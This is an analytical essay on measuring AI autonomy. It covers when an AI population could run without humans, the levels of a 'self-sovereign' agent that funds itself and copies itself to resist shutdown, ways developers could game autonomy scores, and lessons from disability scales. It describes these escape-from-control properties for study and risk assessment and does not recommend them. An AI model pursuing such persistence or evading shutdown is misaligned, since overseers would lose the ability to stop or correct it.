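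Machines might be able to do all the necessary jobs, but too slowly. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) measures how much output a sector would lose if people stopped working in it. Farming would lose 100 per cent, because tractors need drivers. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss first falls below 100 per cent, *parity* when removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories.

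Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI population runs on 1 million servers and a fifth of them wear out each year. The industry makes 2 million new servers a year with people's help and 100,000 without it. Losing that help cuts production by 95 per cent, so AI production has reached adequacy. But the population needs 200,000 replacements a year to stay the same size, so it would shrink without people. If the machines could still make 100,000 servers a year as their numbers fell, the population would level off at 500,000 servers, when 100,000 would wear out each year. Adequacy could therefore be enough for a smaller population to survive.

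### Why the milestone includes deployment

Cotra says ability alone would not meet her definition. Companies might own an AI that could run power plants through robots but still use human crews. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build the robots before the grid failed. She calls the definition's dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" in something people are trying to forecast.

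Her reason is that she expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen. A milestone defined by ability alone would hide this, since they could both give the same date for the ability but very different dates for its use.

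That is a good reason if the aim is to forecast what will happen. But it makes the milestone awkward as a rating of a model, since a model could go from failing to passing just because a company bought more robots. Buterin's definition is closer to a test of ability because it gives the AI a robot body to start with. Anyone who thinks infrastructure is part of the deployment will prefer his version, but it doesn't cover who would build the next body.

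### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

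Lee bases much of this on robots he has reported on. Six years earlier he had written about Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch along pavements. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits are to blame. This is weaker evidence about chip factories than about delivery robots because, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, suggests, companies have a much stronger motive to automate chip production, which already can't keep up with demand.

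His argument about robot bodies is harder to answer. Today's humanoid robots can walk and dance, but they handle objects far less well than people do. They also wear out, and a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor failed can't replace a worker whose body lasts for decades and heals from small injuries. Cotra thinks the bigger obstacle is the software that controls the robots. If she is right, better AI could make the kinds of humanoids we already have useful, and manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of them a year.

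They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that every worker in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to handle a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

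Cotra also asks about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical jobs the AI tells them to. Lee agrees that AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work in a Chilean mine, but someone still has to be there for the other 1 per cent. People would also have to be on site for work on telephone poles, in forests and in crawl spaces all over the world.

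A mining company that automates 99 per cent of its labour saves nearly all its wages, but the mine still stops if the last worker leaves. The last bit of human labour therefore matters more for self-sufficiency than for profit, and rapid progress in robotics could make AI much cheaper to maintain without making it independent. Lee would change his mind if cheap, durable humanoid robots began to take over whole jobs, whereas Cotra would be swayed by any kind of automation spreading through the supply chain. She also considers a route without humanoids, in which very intelligent AIs develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee thinks that could take decades as well.

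Later sources haven't settled the dispute. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a November conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil does expect AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but that is a simple household job. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that a collective of robots could outdo the best humans, but argues that even a superintelligence would need a long time to move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation.

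All sides of this debate lack measurements. Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, recording what people and robots do at each step and how many people the AIs still need. She guesses that they need tens of millions today. Tracking that number would add gradations to the upper part of the scale. An AI population that needed 10,000 people would be much closer to independence than one that needed 10 million, although both would fail the final test.

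### An agent that pays its own bills

AI agents may become financially independent much sooner than they could do without people. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that earns its own living. It has four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it works without people overseeing it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going without a human sponsor.
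- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself to other machines, so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its methods and tools when conditions change.

An agent gains these properties over four levels. At level 1, it uses a sponsor's money and computers. At level 2, it pays its own costs, but a host can still stop it by shutting down its server, however much money the agent has. At level 3, it can start new copies faster than others can take them down, and at level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code. Qu and colleagues analyse agents whose developers have fixed their overall goal, such as earning steady revenue, so even at level 4 these agents would not be completely self-directed.

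To reach level 2, an agent's expected income has to cover its running costs over a chosen period:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

$\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue. The costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about \$200 in a week, and a different system that costs about \$1 an hour to run in some configurations. Suppose one agent had those earnings and that hourly cost. Running the model non-stop for the week's 168 hours would cost \$168, leaving \$32. If tools cost another \$15, a rented server \$10, transaction fees \$2 and failed attempts \$20, the total would be \$215 and the agent would lose \$15 a week. If it could write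 the same posts in 100 hours and then switch off, the total would fall to \$147 and it would make \$53.

A small change in efficiency therefore determines whether such an agent supports itself, and one good week is little evidence that it can continue. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects, where a leading agent of the time completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects. Researchers also test whether models can copy themselves to new machines, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current models couldn't reliably complete key steps.

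Even a profitable agent would depend on people. The money it spends on a rented server helps to pay for the building, the electricity and the technicians. If it moved to another host, it would depend on that company's technicians instead. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as needing no "ongoing human participation in its operational lifecycle". An agent on a rented server meets that definition only if the hosting company's staff don't count as participants. They also mention a website where agents can already hire people for physical jobs, but an agent that used it would still depend on the people it hired.

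Money is useful only while there are people to accept it. If everyone disappeared, two agents on the same server would stop running at the same time, even if one had a million dollars and the other had nothing.

The four levels still measure something worthwhile, because an agent that could pay for its own server would survive if its developer went bankrupt or lost interest, and a sponsored agent might not. But level 4, although described in terms of sovereignty, is well below the top of a scale that measures independence from people.

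### Which parts are software

An independent AI would have to solve programming problems and also do mining and construction. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, sorts 21 "self-sustaining technologies" into five domains, some of which depend much more on physical work than others.

| Domain | Technologies | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing, spare parts and materials, robustness and security, physical protection, self-replication | Mostly physical, except for self-diagnosis and parts of security |
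| Resources | Energy supply, energy efficiency, acquiring materials | Mostly physical, though software can ration energy |
| Recognition and sensing | Recognising objects and events, advanced sensors | Software for recognition, hardware for sensors |
| Learning and adaptation | Evolutionary computing, self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning, transfer learning | Software, running on hardware from the first domain |
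| Communication and cooperation | Communication networks, communication between agents, judgement by human ethics, judgement by AI ethics, forming new ethical standards | Mostly software, apart from the networks |

The last column is an interpretation of Yamakawa's descriptions. The three ethical items aren't needed to keep a machine in working order, so a scale of operational self-sufficiency could leave them out. Yamakawa includes them because AIs would have to cooperate with one another and with people.

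Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be, from 1 (solvable within a few years at most) to 5 (possibly more than a century away). They rated each technology separately for AI with full human support, remote support, and no support on Earth or in space. In four of the five experiments, the ratings rose as human support fell. For AI with no human support on Earth, the ratings in two of these experiments placed many of the technologies a century or more away. In the other two, the ratings corresponded to several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and the ethical abilities.

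In the fifth experiment, Gemini rated most technologies easiest for AIs alone in space, reversing the pattern it had followed in the fourth. Yamakawa suggests possible reasons, such as plentiful solar energy and fewer causes of breakdown, but he also told the chatbots to assume that the basic difficulties of building there were already solved. Gemini's conflicting results are a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, and Yamakawa warns against relying on them too much. One set of numbers came from a version of ChatGPT whose information ended in September 2021.

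Newer evidence suggests that the ratings for software are out of date. Yamakawa expected this, because research on learning needn't wait for physical experiments and AI can help to do it. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI already helps to develop future models, though as an assistant to human programmers. In April, Cotra thought that AI research would stop within weeks if agents took it over completely, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that they were already adequate. The best agents in Fu and colleagues' tests also repair well over half of the software faults they face, so self-diagnosis looks much less than several decades away.

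The physical domains have no comparable results. Humanoid robots exist in the thousands but aren't yet very useful, and none of these sources describes machines that run a mine, a chip factory and a power station without staff. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that energy, carbon emissions and water place hard limits on AI that better hardware and software can't fully offset. A model might therefore know how to do every job on Cotra's list long before machines could do them all.

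### One model and a whole population

Humanity is self-sufficient, though hardly any individual is. No single person can make a computer from raw materials or do every job in a hospital. The standards at the top of the scale also apply to groups. Cotra refers to a population, and Yamakawa's unsupported cases assume a society of many AI systems. In a second paper for the same conference, Yamakawa (2024) expects self-sustaining "digital life forms" to appear several decades to a few hundred years after superintelligence. Even Buterin's single AI would presumably need more than one robot body to keep a civilisation running.

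Unlike a human population, an AI population might consist entirely of copies of the same model. The same weights could control a mining robot in one place and a lithography machine in another. Even then, the population's independence would belong to the models, robots, factories and power plants together, not to the model alone. Replacing the model with another that could do the same jobs would leave the population just as independent, but with either model the population could not survive without the robots.

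Suppose there are 100 essential jobs and a population of 100 specialist models, each able to do a different one. Together they could survive without people, although each model would depend on the other 99. It would be wrong to give the population a low score because none of its members could survive alone, just as it would be wrong to call humanity dependent because a surgeon can't grow wheat.

A single model can therefore become more independent of people without becoming better able to take care of itself. If a robot controlled by another model replaces a coding agent's dead power supply, the agent no longer needs a human technician for that repair, but its ability to look after itself hasn't changed. An evaluator who rates the agent's own self-sufficiency shouldn't give it credit for the robot's work.

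Counting how many of the essential jobs a model can do doesn't solve the problem either, because one missing job can stop everything. If $s_j$ is the time that the servers would keep running with nobody to do job $j$, then the survival time after everyone disappears is roughly

$$S = \min_j s_j$$

where the minimum covers every job that machines can't yet do. Suppose that the servers would last a week without people to run the grid, two years without people to replace broken parts, and eight years without people to make chips. If AIs took over the factories and the repairs but not the grid, they would be doing two of the three jobs, and the servers would still stop after a week. If they took over only the grid, the servers would last for two years.

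A model's score shouldn't fall just because the model can't run the world's industry alone, since every current model would then score zero. An evaluator could compare two models by connecting each to the same robots and machines, giving them the same maintenance jobs, and recording which jobs still needed a person.

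## One autonomy score or several separate ones

Suppose an evaluator has tested two systems and given each a value from 0 to 1 on two dimensions. The hosted coding agent gets 0.8 for self-directedness, because it follows its own plan for hours, but only 0.1 for self-sufficiency, because it can repair almost nothing that keeps it running. A distant spacecraft gets 0.4 and 0.8, because it takes most of its orders from Earth but deals with most of its own faults. The values are invented, but any evaluator who measures both dimensions has to decide how to present them. There are four main options:

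- *Deduct points.* Start from self-directedness and subtract something for dependence.
- *Average.* Combine the two values in a weighted mean.
- *Require a minimum.* Report self-directedness alone, but only for systems whose self-sufficiency reaches a set level.
- *Report an autonomy profile.* Print the two values side by side, without a total.

In the table, $D$ is self-directedness and $S$ is self-sufficiency, so $1 - S$ is dependence.

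| Method | Coding agent | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct half the dependence, $D - 0.5(1 - S)$ | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Minimum self-sufficiency of 0.5 | No score | 0.40 |
| Autonomy profile | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.8 |

The agent leads after the deduction, and the spacecraft leads on both means. With the minimum, only the spacecraft gets a score at all.

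### What each method assumes

Deducting points for dependence assumes that the score should measure self-directedness and that dependence detracts from it. Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) similarly argues that, other things being equal, a research demonstration shows more progress if people did less fine-tuning to achieve it. But it also warns that more human input can accompany more progress, when that input lets people and machines together do better than before. A coding agent and a spacecraft differ greatly in other ways, so the argument gives little support for deducting points when comparing them.

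Deduction is also a form of averaging. If the evaluator subtracts $k$ points for complete dependence, then

$$D - k(1 - S) = (1 + k)\left[\frac{1}{1+k}\,D + \frac{k}{1+k}\,S\right] - k$$

The expression in square brackets is a weighted arithmetic mean. Multiplying it by $1 + k$ and subtracting $k$ changes the scores but not the ranking, so an evaluator who deducts points for dependence is implicitly choosing weights. For example, deducting half the dependence ranks systems exactly as a mean that gives self-directedness two thirds of the weight.

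Averaging assumes that strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on the other. In an equally weighted arithmetic mean, an extra 0.1 of self-directedness makes up for a loss of 0.1 of self-sufficiency, whatever the system's starting scores. In a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving the other. The geometric mean gives uneven systems a lower score than the arithmetic mean does, and a system with a zero on either dimension gets zero overall.

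If the score requires a minimum level of self-sufficiency, a system below that level can't make up the shortfall with other strengths, such as planning. This makes sense for a space probe, because a clever plan is no use once the power has failed. Above the minimum, though, extra self-sufficiency doesn't raise the score.

A profile of separate scores requires the fewest assumptions about what matters, but readers must weigh the scores themselves. Some readers have good reason to want a single number. Trumpler and colleagues complain that sorting agents into a few levels is too coarse for a company that wants to track an agent's autonomy from development to retirement, and they designed their score to change continuously. A company could track two scores almost as easily as one, but it would need a rule for what to do when they moved in opposite directions.

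### How the weights decide the ranking

Let $w$ be the weight on self-directedness, so that self-sufficiency gets $1 - w$. The arithmetic means are

$$\text{agent: } 0.8w + 0.1(1 - w) = 0.1 + 0.7w$$

$$\text{spacecraft: } 0.4w + 0.8(1 - w) = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

The agent leads when $0.1 + 0.7w > 0.8 - 0.4w$, which means $1.1w > 0.7$, or $w$ greater than about 0.64.

For the geometric mean, the agent leads when

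$$0.8^{w} \times 0.1^{1-w} > 0.4^{w} \times 0.8^{1-w}$$

Dividing both sides by $0.4^{w} \times 0.1^{1-w}$ leaves $2^{w} > 8^{1-w}$. Since $8 = 2^3$, this is the same as $w > 3(1 - w)$, or $w > 0.75$.

For any $w$ between 0.64 and 0.75, the arithmetic and geometric means rank the agent and the spacecraft differently. At $w = 0.7$, the agent leads by 0.59 to 0.52 on the arithmetic mean, but the spacecraft leads by 0.49 to 0.43 on the geometric mean.

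The evaluator cannot determine $w$ by testing either machine further. It depends on how much self-directedness someone would give up for more self-sufficiency, and a software developer and a mission planner would choose differently. Any single ranking of these two systems is therefore for a particular kind of user, whether or not the evaluator says which.

In some comparisons, the ranking is the same whatever the weights and whichever of the two means is used. If a warehouse robot scores 0.2 and 0.3, the spacecraft ranks above it because it scores higher on both dimensions, which the profile alone shows.

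### How developers could game each method

Deducting points for human work gives a developer a reason to shift that work to people the evaluator doesn't count. When companies automated their call centres, they cut their labour costs, but callers spent more of their own time struggling with menus and speech recognition. An AI company could likewise dismiss its on-call engineers and tell customers to restart their own agents. Unless the evaluator counts those restarts, the deduction shrinks even though people are doing as much work as before.

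An average can be manipulated through the choice of faults. Suppose the coding agent's developer persuades the evaluator to double the fault list by adding faults that both systems always repair. The agent's self-sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the spacecraft's from 0.8 to 0.9. With equal weights, the agent now leads by 0.68 to 0.65 on the arithmetic mean and by 0.66 to 0.60 on the geometric mean, although neither system has changed. Publishing the fault list and the weights before the test would make this much harder.

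If a system has to reach a *minimum*, its developer can repeat a failed test. Suppose a system must repair at least 10 of 20 faults to pass, and it repairs 40 per cent of such faults in the long run. It has about a 24 per cent chance of passing by luck. If it gets three independent attempts and only the best one counts, the chance rises to 57 per cent. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts and counting all of them.

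Profiles offer the most room for selective advertising. A developer can quote a score of 0.8 on one dimension and leave out a 0.1 on another, or propose so many dimensions that every product is best at something. It can also leave a dimension untested if its product would probably score badly there. An evaluator can prevent most of this by always publishing the same few scores together and marking any that are untested.

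### Chojecki's Autonomous AI Scale

The Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale, which Chojecki proposed in 2025, uses some version of all four methods. It rates a system on ten "axes": autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool economy, self-revision, coordination, embodiment, accuracy about the world, and economic throughput. The axis named autonomy comes from

$$\hat{A} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}, \qquad m_i = \min(1,\ a_i / H)$$

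Here $n$ is the number of test tasks, $m_i$ is the credit for task $i$, $a_i$ is the number of uninterrupted actions on that task, and $H$ is a cap that stops very long runs from inflating the result. The evaluator then rescales $\hat{A}$ so that a chosen baseline becomes 0 and a chosen target becomes 1.

Suppose $H$ is 50 and the coding agent takes 100, 50 and 20 uninterrupted actions on three tasks. Then $\hat{A} = (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8$. If $H$ were 200, the same runs would give 0.28. An agent that finished a task alone in 10 actions would score only 0.2 on that task if $H$ were 50, so the formula can penalise efficiency. Chojecki suggests setting $H$ separately for each field and also reporting the share of tasks completed without human intervention, which would partly correct for this. $\hat{A}$ does not change if a technician replaces a part between tasks.

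The overall AAI-Index is a weighted geometric mean of the axes:

$$C = \left(\prod_{x} x^{w_x}\right)^{1/W}, \qquad W = \sum_x w_x$$

where $x$ runs over the axis values and $w_x$ is the weight of each. By default every weight is 1, except 1.5 for self-revision and 0.5 for embodiment, so the weights add up to 10 and autonomy has a tenth of the total. Doubling a system's autonomy from 0.4 to 0.8, with everything else unchanged, would raise its index by only about 7 per cent. An optional penalty then deducts from the index when a system's weakest axis is far below its median one. Applied to the two-value example, it would cut the coding agent from 0.28 to 0.13 and the spacecraft from 0.57 to 0.46.

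None of the ten axes measures whether a system can keep itself running. The scale deals with that through a separate requirement called *maintenance closure*. To pass, a system must keep at least a share $\alpha$ of its starting index for $Y$ days while testers change things around it, such as user interfaces and software libraries, "with zero human patches". In symbols, if $C_0$ is the starting index and $C(t)$ is the index after $t$ days,

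$$C(t) \ge \alpha\, C_0 \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le Y$$

The levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, "full AGI", with a further level for superintelligence. AAI-2 requires maintenance closure with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $Y = 7$, so a system that starts at 0.50 must stay at or above 0.40 for a week. AAI-3 adds *expansion closure*, in which the system finds, installs and uses at least one new family of tools. Its results on tasks that need the tools must show a statistically significant improvement, which must disappear when testers remove the tools. AAI-4 requires the system to sustain both kinds of closure.

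Because maintenance is a separate requirement, a system that plans very well but fails when a library changes can't reach AAI-2. But the test covers only part of operational self-sufficiency. A "patch" normally means a change to software, so the coding agent could apparently pass even if technicians replaced its power supply twice in the same week. Testing a system on interface changes also shows little about whether it could deal with failing disks or an exhausted hosting budget.

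For robots, Chojecki adds "Recovery Autonomy", which looks much more like the share of faults repaired without help. It is the share of recoverable faults from which the robot recovers by itself, and it must reach 0.5 for AAI-2, 0.7 for AAI-3 and 0.9 for AAI-4. He keeps it outside the index so that high scores on other measures can't make up for a low one here, and notes that a robot which usually succeeds but seldom recovers may be relying on people to reset it. His examples of faults are a slipping grip, a blocked view and a plan that leads nowhere. These are failures in the task, so a worn-out motor would be a better test of upkeep. He sets no equivalent requirement for software agents.

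Chojecki's numerical results come from a simulation with made-up values. He tested no real agents and left the construction of the test tasks to later work. The simulated values also conflict with his formula. Two of the four simulated systems, a scripted bot and an ordinary language-model agent, have 0.00 for self-revision. One zero should make the whole index zero, but the table lists 0.13 and 0.40, and rounding is too small to explain the 0.40. The definitions of AAI-0 and AAI-1 both specify a self-revision value of exactly zero, so every system at those two levels should have an index of zero, even if some are much better than others. If the geometric mean included self-sufficiency, every system that couldn't repair any of the injected faults would also have an index of zero.

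### Listing the resources beside the performance

Developers could instead publish what a system uses alongside what it achieves. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) propose this for AI research in general in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*. They list eight resources: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human "manipulation" (including oversight and teaching), computation, networks and time. The list covers dependence on data centres, curated data and human maintenance. They also say that using people to improve a system's performance reduces its autonomy.

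They allow for a single total when the user's preferences are known. If $\psi$ is performance and $r_x$ is the amount used of resource $x$, a simple version of the total is

$$U = B(\psi) - \sum_x C_x(r_x)$$

where $B$ is the benefit of the performance to that user and $C_x$ is what the resource costs her. This is a deduction for dependence, but with prices that come from one user's needs. A large technology company might happily pay for much more computation to get a slightly faster system, whereas a start-up might see no value in the exchange.

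When users' preferences differ or are unknown, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues look for the *Pareto front*, the set of systems for which no rival is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The coding agent and the spacecraft would be on the front, but the warehouse robot would not.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried this on DeepMind's programs for playing Go, comparing strength of play, computation and reliance on human players, which they measured by the rating of the players a program learned from. AlphaGo Zero played better than the earlier AlphaGo Fan, with less computation and no human games, so AlphaGo Fan was off the front. AlphaZero was off the front too, although they regard it as a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi, since generality wasn't one of the three dimensions. A profile, like a total, can mislead by omission, and one that leaves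 out human maintenance will make heavily maintained systems look better than they are.

Gaps in published research made even this comparison difficult. None of the papers on the five Go programs or the 20 Atari-playing systems reported hardware as the proposal would require, and hardly any of the Atari papers reported human manipulation. The papers show how easily researchers neglect these inputs, but they date from 2018 or earlier, so they don't show what developers disclose today.

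Separate entries also keep one-off costs apart from recurring ones. If developing a system costs $C$ and serving customer $j$ costs $C^j$, the average cost for $n$ customers is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$$

Suppose people spend 10,000 hours preparing training data for a model with a million customers, and technicians spend two minutes a month per customer keeping it running. Preparing the data takes 36 seconds of human work per customer, once, while maintenance takes 24 minutes per customer every year. A single deduction for "human work" would hide that the data work per customer shrinks as more customers join, while the maintenance work per customer does not.

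### What disability measurement separates

Doctors and therapists have long had to describe what people can do separately from the help they receive. WHO's *The ICF* (2024) describes the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, which the World Health Assembly approved in 2001. The classification distinguishes *capacity*, which is what someone can do in a standardised environment such as a clinic, from *performance*, which is what they do in their usual environment. The gap between the two shows what a change of surroundings might achieve. WHO gives the example of two men with spinal cord injuries. One faces unsuitable buildings and public transport and has trouble getting work. The other has helpful technology, buildings and family, and has no problems with employment, sport or leisure.

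Further codes record capacity *with* assistance and performance *without* it. Scoring the coding agent this way gives four figures instead of one. Each invented value below is the share of faults after which the agent is running again within an hour.

| | Without human help | With human help |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test machine | 10% | 90% |
| Its usual data centre | 40% | 99% |

Even without human help, the agent recovers more often in its usual data centre, because software can move it to spare servers in the building. Reading down a column shows what the equipment contributes, and reading across a row shows what people contribute. Someone who saw only the 99 per cent figure would think the agent was nearly indestructible, while one who saw only the 10 per cent figure would expect it to be offline most of the time.

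The Functional Independence Measure (FIM) goes further into the difference between equipment and people. It covers 18 everyday activities, such as eating, bathing and climbing stairs. Staff give each a level from 1 to 7, which the UK FIM+FAM Users Group's *The UK FIM+FAM (Functional Assessment Measure)* (2012) defines roughly as follows:

| Level | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| 7 | No helper and no device, and does the activity safely in reasonable time |
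| 6 | No helper, but uses a device, takes longer or raises some concern about safety |
| 5 | Supervision, prompting or help with setting up |
| 4 | A little help, doing at least 75 per cent of the task alone |
| 3 | More help, doing 50 to 74 per cent alone |
| 2 | A lot of help, doing 25 to 49 per cent alone |
| 1 | Total help, doing less than 25 per cent alone |

Using a device lowers the score by one level, whereas relying on a helper can lower it by six. By analogy, a coding agent that recovers using a spare server and restart software would be at level 6, and one that needs a technician would be at level 5 or below. Human maintenance can therefore lower the score much more than equipment does.

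The scale also needs conventions about what to ignore. Dentures don't count as a device for eating, and staff rate eating only once the food is on the table. Who cooked the meal therefore doesn't affect the eating level, although the UK version has an optional module with separate entries for shopping and preparing meals. An evaluator could likewise assume electricity is available when rating an AI system's recovery from faults, and record who supplies it in a separate entry.

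Adding up the 18 levels again hides which activities a patient needs help with. Strokengine's *Functional Independence Measure (FIM)* gives the range as 18 to 126 and warns that the sum may mislead, because the steps between levels aren't equally difficult. A patient at level 6 for everything uses devices but never needs another person's help, and her total is 108. Another patient, at level 7 for 15 activities and level 1 for bathing, using the toilet and getting out of bed, also totals 108, but he can't live alone.

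Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, has moved towards separate entries. Its assessment for rehabilitation hospitals dropped the FIM from the 2020 financial year (Federal Register, 2018). For patients' abilities before their illness, the replacement counts people as independent if they managed without a helper, "with or without an assistive device", according to the *IRF-PAI Manual* (2019) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A different item records which devices they used (CMS, 2020). CMS (2019) says that the new items for self-care and mobility reflect the use of resources better than the FIM did. That is some evidence that the change did no harm, but it doesn't show that separating devices from helpers caused the improvement, because the new items differ from the FIM in several ways.

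None of these health measures would replace a score for self-directedness. The FIM doesn't measure whether people are in charge of their helpers, so someone who hires, instructs and dismisses an assistant gets the same score as someone whose carers decide everything.

### Which report suits which reader

WHO says that the line between disability and no disability depends on the purpose for drawing it, and that its classification supports a profile rather than a yes-or-no answer. People who read autonomy scores have equally varied purposes.

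A buyer can use a profile of separate scores to work out her own total. She knows what an hour of her staff's time costs and how much harm an outage would do, so she can supply the weights an evaluator would have to guess. If she runs a research station with no winter flights, she should first set a minimum, such as eight months without a technician, and compare only the systems that meet it. A developer buying a hosted agent can skip that step and compare how often each agent will consult her and how often each service is down.

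A buyer may also want to know how good the results are for a given amount of supervision. Chojecki proposes a curve, the "delegability frontier", that shows the best quality a system can reach at each level of allowed human help. If full supervision means 20 interventions per task, a buyer who can provide 5 finds the quality to expect at an autonomy demand of 0.75.

It could be dangerous for a regulator to combine the values. Suppose a rule requires extra oversight for any system with an arithmetic mean above 0.5. The coding agent, at 0.45, would be exempt even though it directs its own work for hours. An agent with 0.8 for self-directedness and 0.3 for self-sufficiency would have a mean of 0.55, but its developer could escape the rule by removing the automatic restart software, which would lower self-sufficiency to 0.1. The agent would be just as free to do harm while it was running. Separate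 thresholds avoid this. High self-directedness would trigger checks on what a system may do, and high self-sufficiency would trigger checks on whether people can still stop it.

A *risk assessor* concerned about outages needs the results for each type of fault, because the overall self-sufficiency value is too coarse. If the concern is an agent that acts on its own plans and recovers from attempts to shut it down, both dimensions matter together. The assessor can then combine them by taking the lower of the two values, which is high only when both are high. This gives the coding agent 0.1 and the spacecraft 0.4. The assessor should still keep the separate values, since giving a coding agent like this one the ability to restart itself could raise the combined figure very quickly.

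Someone judging a claim of general intelligence needs to know which definition the claim relies on. For a test of mental abilities like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, self-sufficiency is irrelevant, and the report should give the test results and the machine the model ran on. OpenAI's charter definition mentions high autonomy, so judging a claim based on it also requires the self-directedness value. Chojecki requires sustained maintenance closure for full AGI, so a model could get full marks on the test of mental abilities and still fall short of AAI-4 because engineers had to patch it every week.
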